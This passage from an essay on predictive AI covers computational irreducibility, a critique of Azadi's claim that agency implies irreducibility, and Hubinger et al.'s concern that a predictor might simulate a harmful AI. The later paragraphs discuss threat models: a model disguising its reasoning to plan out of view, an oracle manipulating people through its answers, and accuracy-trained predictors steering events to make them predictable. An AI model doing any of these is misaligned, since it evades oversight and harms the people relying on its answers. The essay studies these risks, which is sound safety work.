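For real events, it is often best to ask a coarser question, such as how likely it is to rain. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* gives a mathematical example. A computer can check in polynomial time whether a large number is prime, while finding its factors appears to be much harder. But the Rule 110 example shows that a coarse answer can be honest and still nearly useless.

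Declining to answer makes sense when a wrong answer would be harmful and the model's probabilities add little to what the user already knows. But a model usually can't determine whether no shortcut exists or it just hasn't found one. It can still explain which steps it would have to run and estimate how long they would take, so the user can decide whether the answer is worth the time.

The worst response is to guess a colour and present it as calculated. A model that always answered "black" would be wrong about 43% of the time, and the user could not tell this from its answer.

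### Does simulation turn a predictor into an agent?

If a predictive AI has to run long simulations, some of them might contain people or AI systems that plan. Does the predictor then become an agent with goals of its own?

In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) calls a system autonomous if it keeps an internal state, chooses actions partly by its own logic, and can observe and change its environment. Azadi argues that an autonomous system able to pursue arbitrary goals must be able to run any program. If so, some questions about whether it will reach its goals are undecidable, and its behaviour can be irreducible.

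Even if Azadi is right that agency implies irreducibility, an irreducible process need not be an agent. Rule 110, for example, can run any program but has no goals.

Azadi's argument that autonomous systems can run any program also has problems. Azadi constructs one that does, which leaves open whether all of them can. A programmable thermostat has an internal clock, follows its own schedule, and both measures and changes the temperature. It therefore seems to meet the definition of autonomy, yet anyone who knows the schedule and the room temperature can predict what it will do.

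Azadi's formal definition of irreducibility is also too strict. It requires the shortest program that computes the outcome from the starting state to be about as long as the number of steps the process takes. But the process's own program always computes the outcome, and its length doesn't grow with the number of steps. Rule 30 fits into one line of code however long it runs, so it fails the definition, as does any other process with a fixed program and no limit on its running time.

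Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised a more practical concern in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). Suppose someone asks a powerful predictor to predict the text of the best research paper of 2040. The predictor may conclude that an AI will probably have written it, and then predict what that AI would write. If the imagined AI has harmful aims, the text may serve those aims, even though the predictor has none. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest asking for work that people are likely to have produced, for example by specifying a world in which advanced AI has not been built.

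A predictor can simulate a plan without having one. To predict a chess program's next move, for example, it may have to repeat much of the program's search for a winning move. It doesn't need the goal of winning to do this, and it would report a losing move if the program were going to play one. But a person who plays the predicted moves gets nearly the same result as one who uses the chess program, so a predicted plan can have the effects of a real one if someone carries it out.

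This risk depends less on the number of steps than on the subject of the question and what people do with the answer. A ten-day weather forecast can take 1,440 dependent steps without the program ever comparing possible actions and choosing the one with the best result. But a single pass can produce a persuasive message that a person with harmful aims might have written.

Serial depth still matters because difficult planning needs it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a standard planning problem, choosing a series of actions when their results are partly random, is P-complete. If P differs from NC, a shallow network can't solve it in general. A predictor with low opaque depth can therefore do only limited hidden planning, and would have to do more elaborate planning in text that people can read. This protection is weaker if the model can disguise its reasoning or do more of it within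 a pass.

Earlier proposals for predictive AI also saw the danger as coming from something other than the number of steps. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that an AI that only answers questions would probably be safer than one free to act, but still dangerous, partly because its answers could manipulate people. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes and use those explanations to answer questions with probabilities. They want it to have no goals of its own, and the probabilities would let it express uncertainty when it can't work out the answer.

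Running a simulator is an action, and how much that matters depends on what the predictor is allowed to do. A system that can only send inputs to a fixed weather model has almost no way to affect the world except through its answers, while one that can write and run any code, rent computers or contact people for data has many other ways. If its training rewards only accuracy, it might also learn to make events easier to predict, even if it has never simulated an agent.
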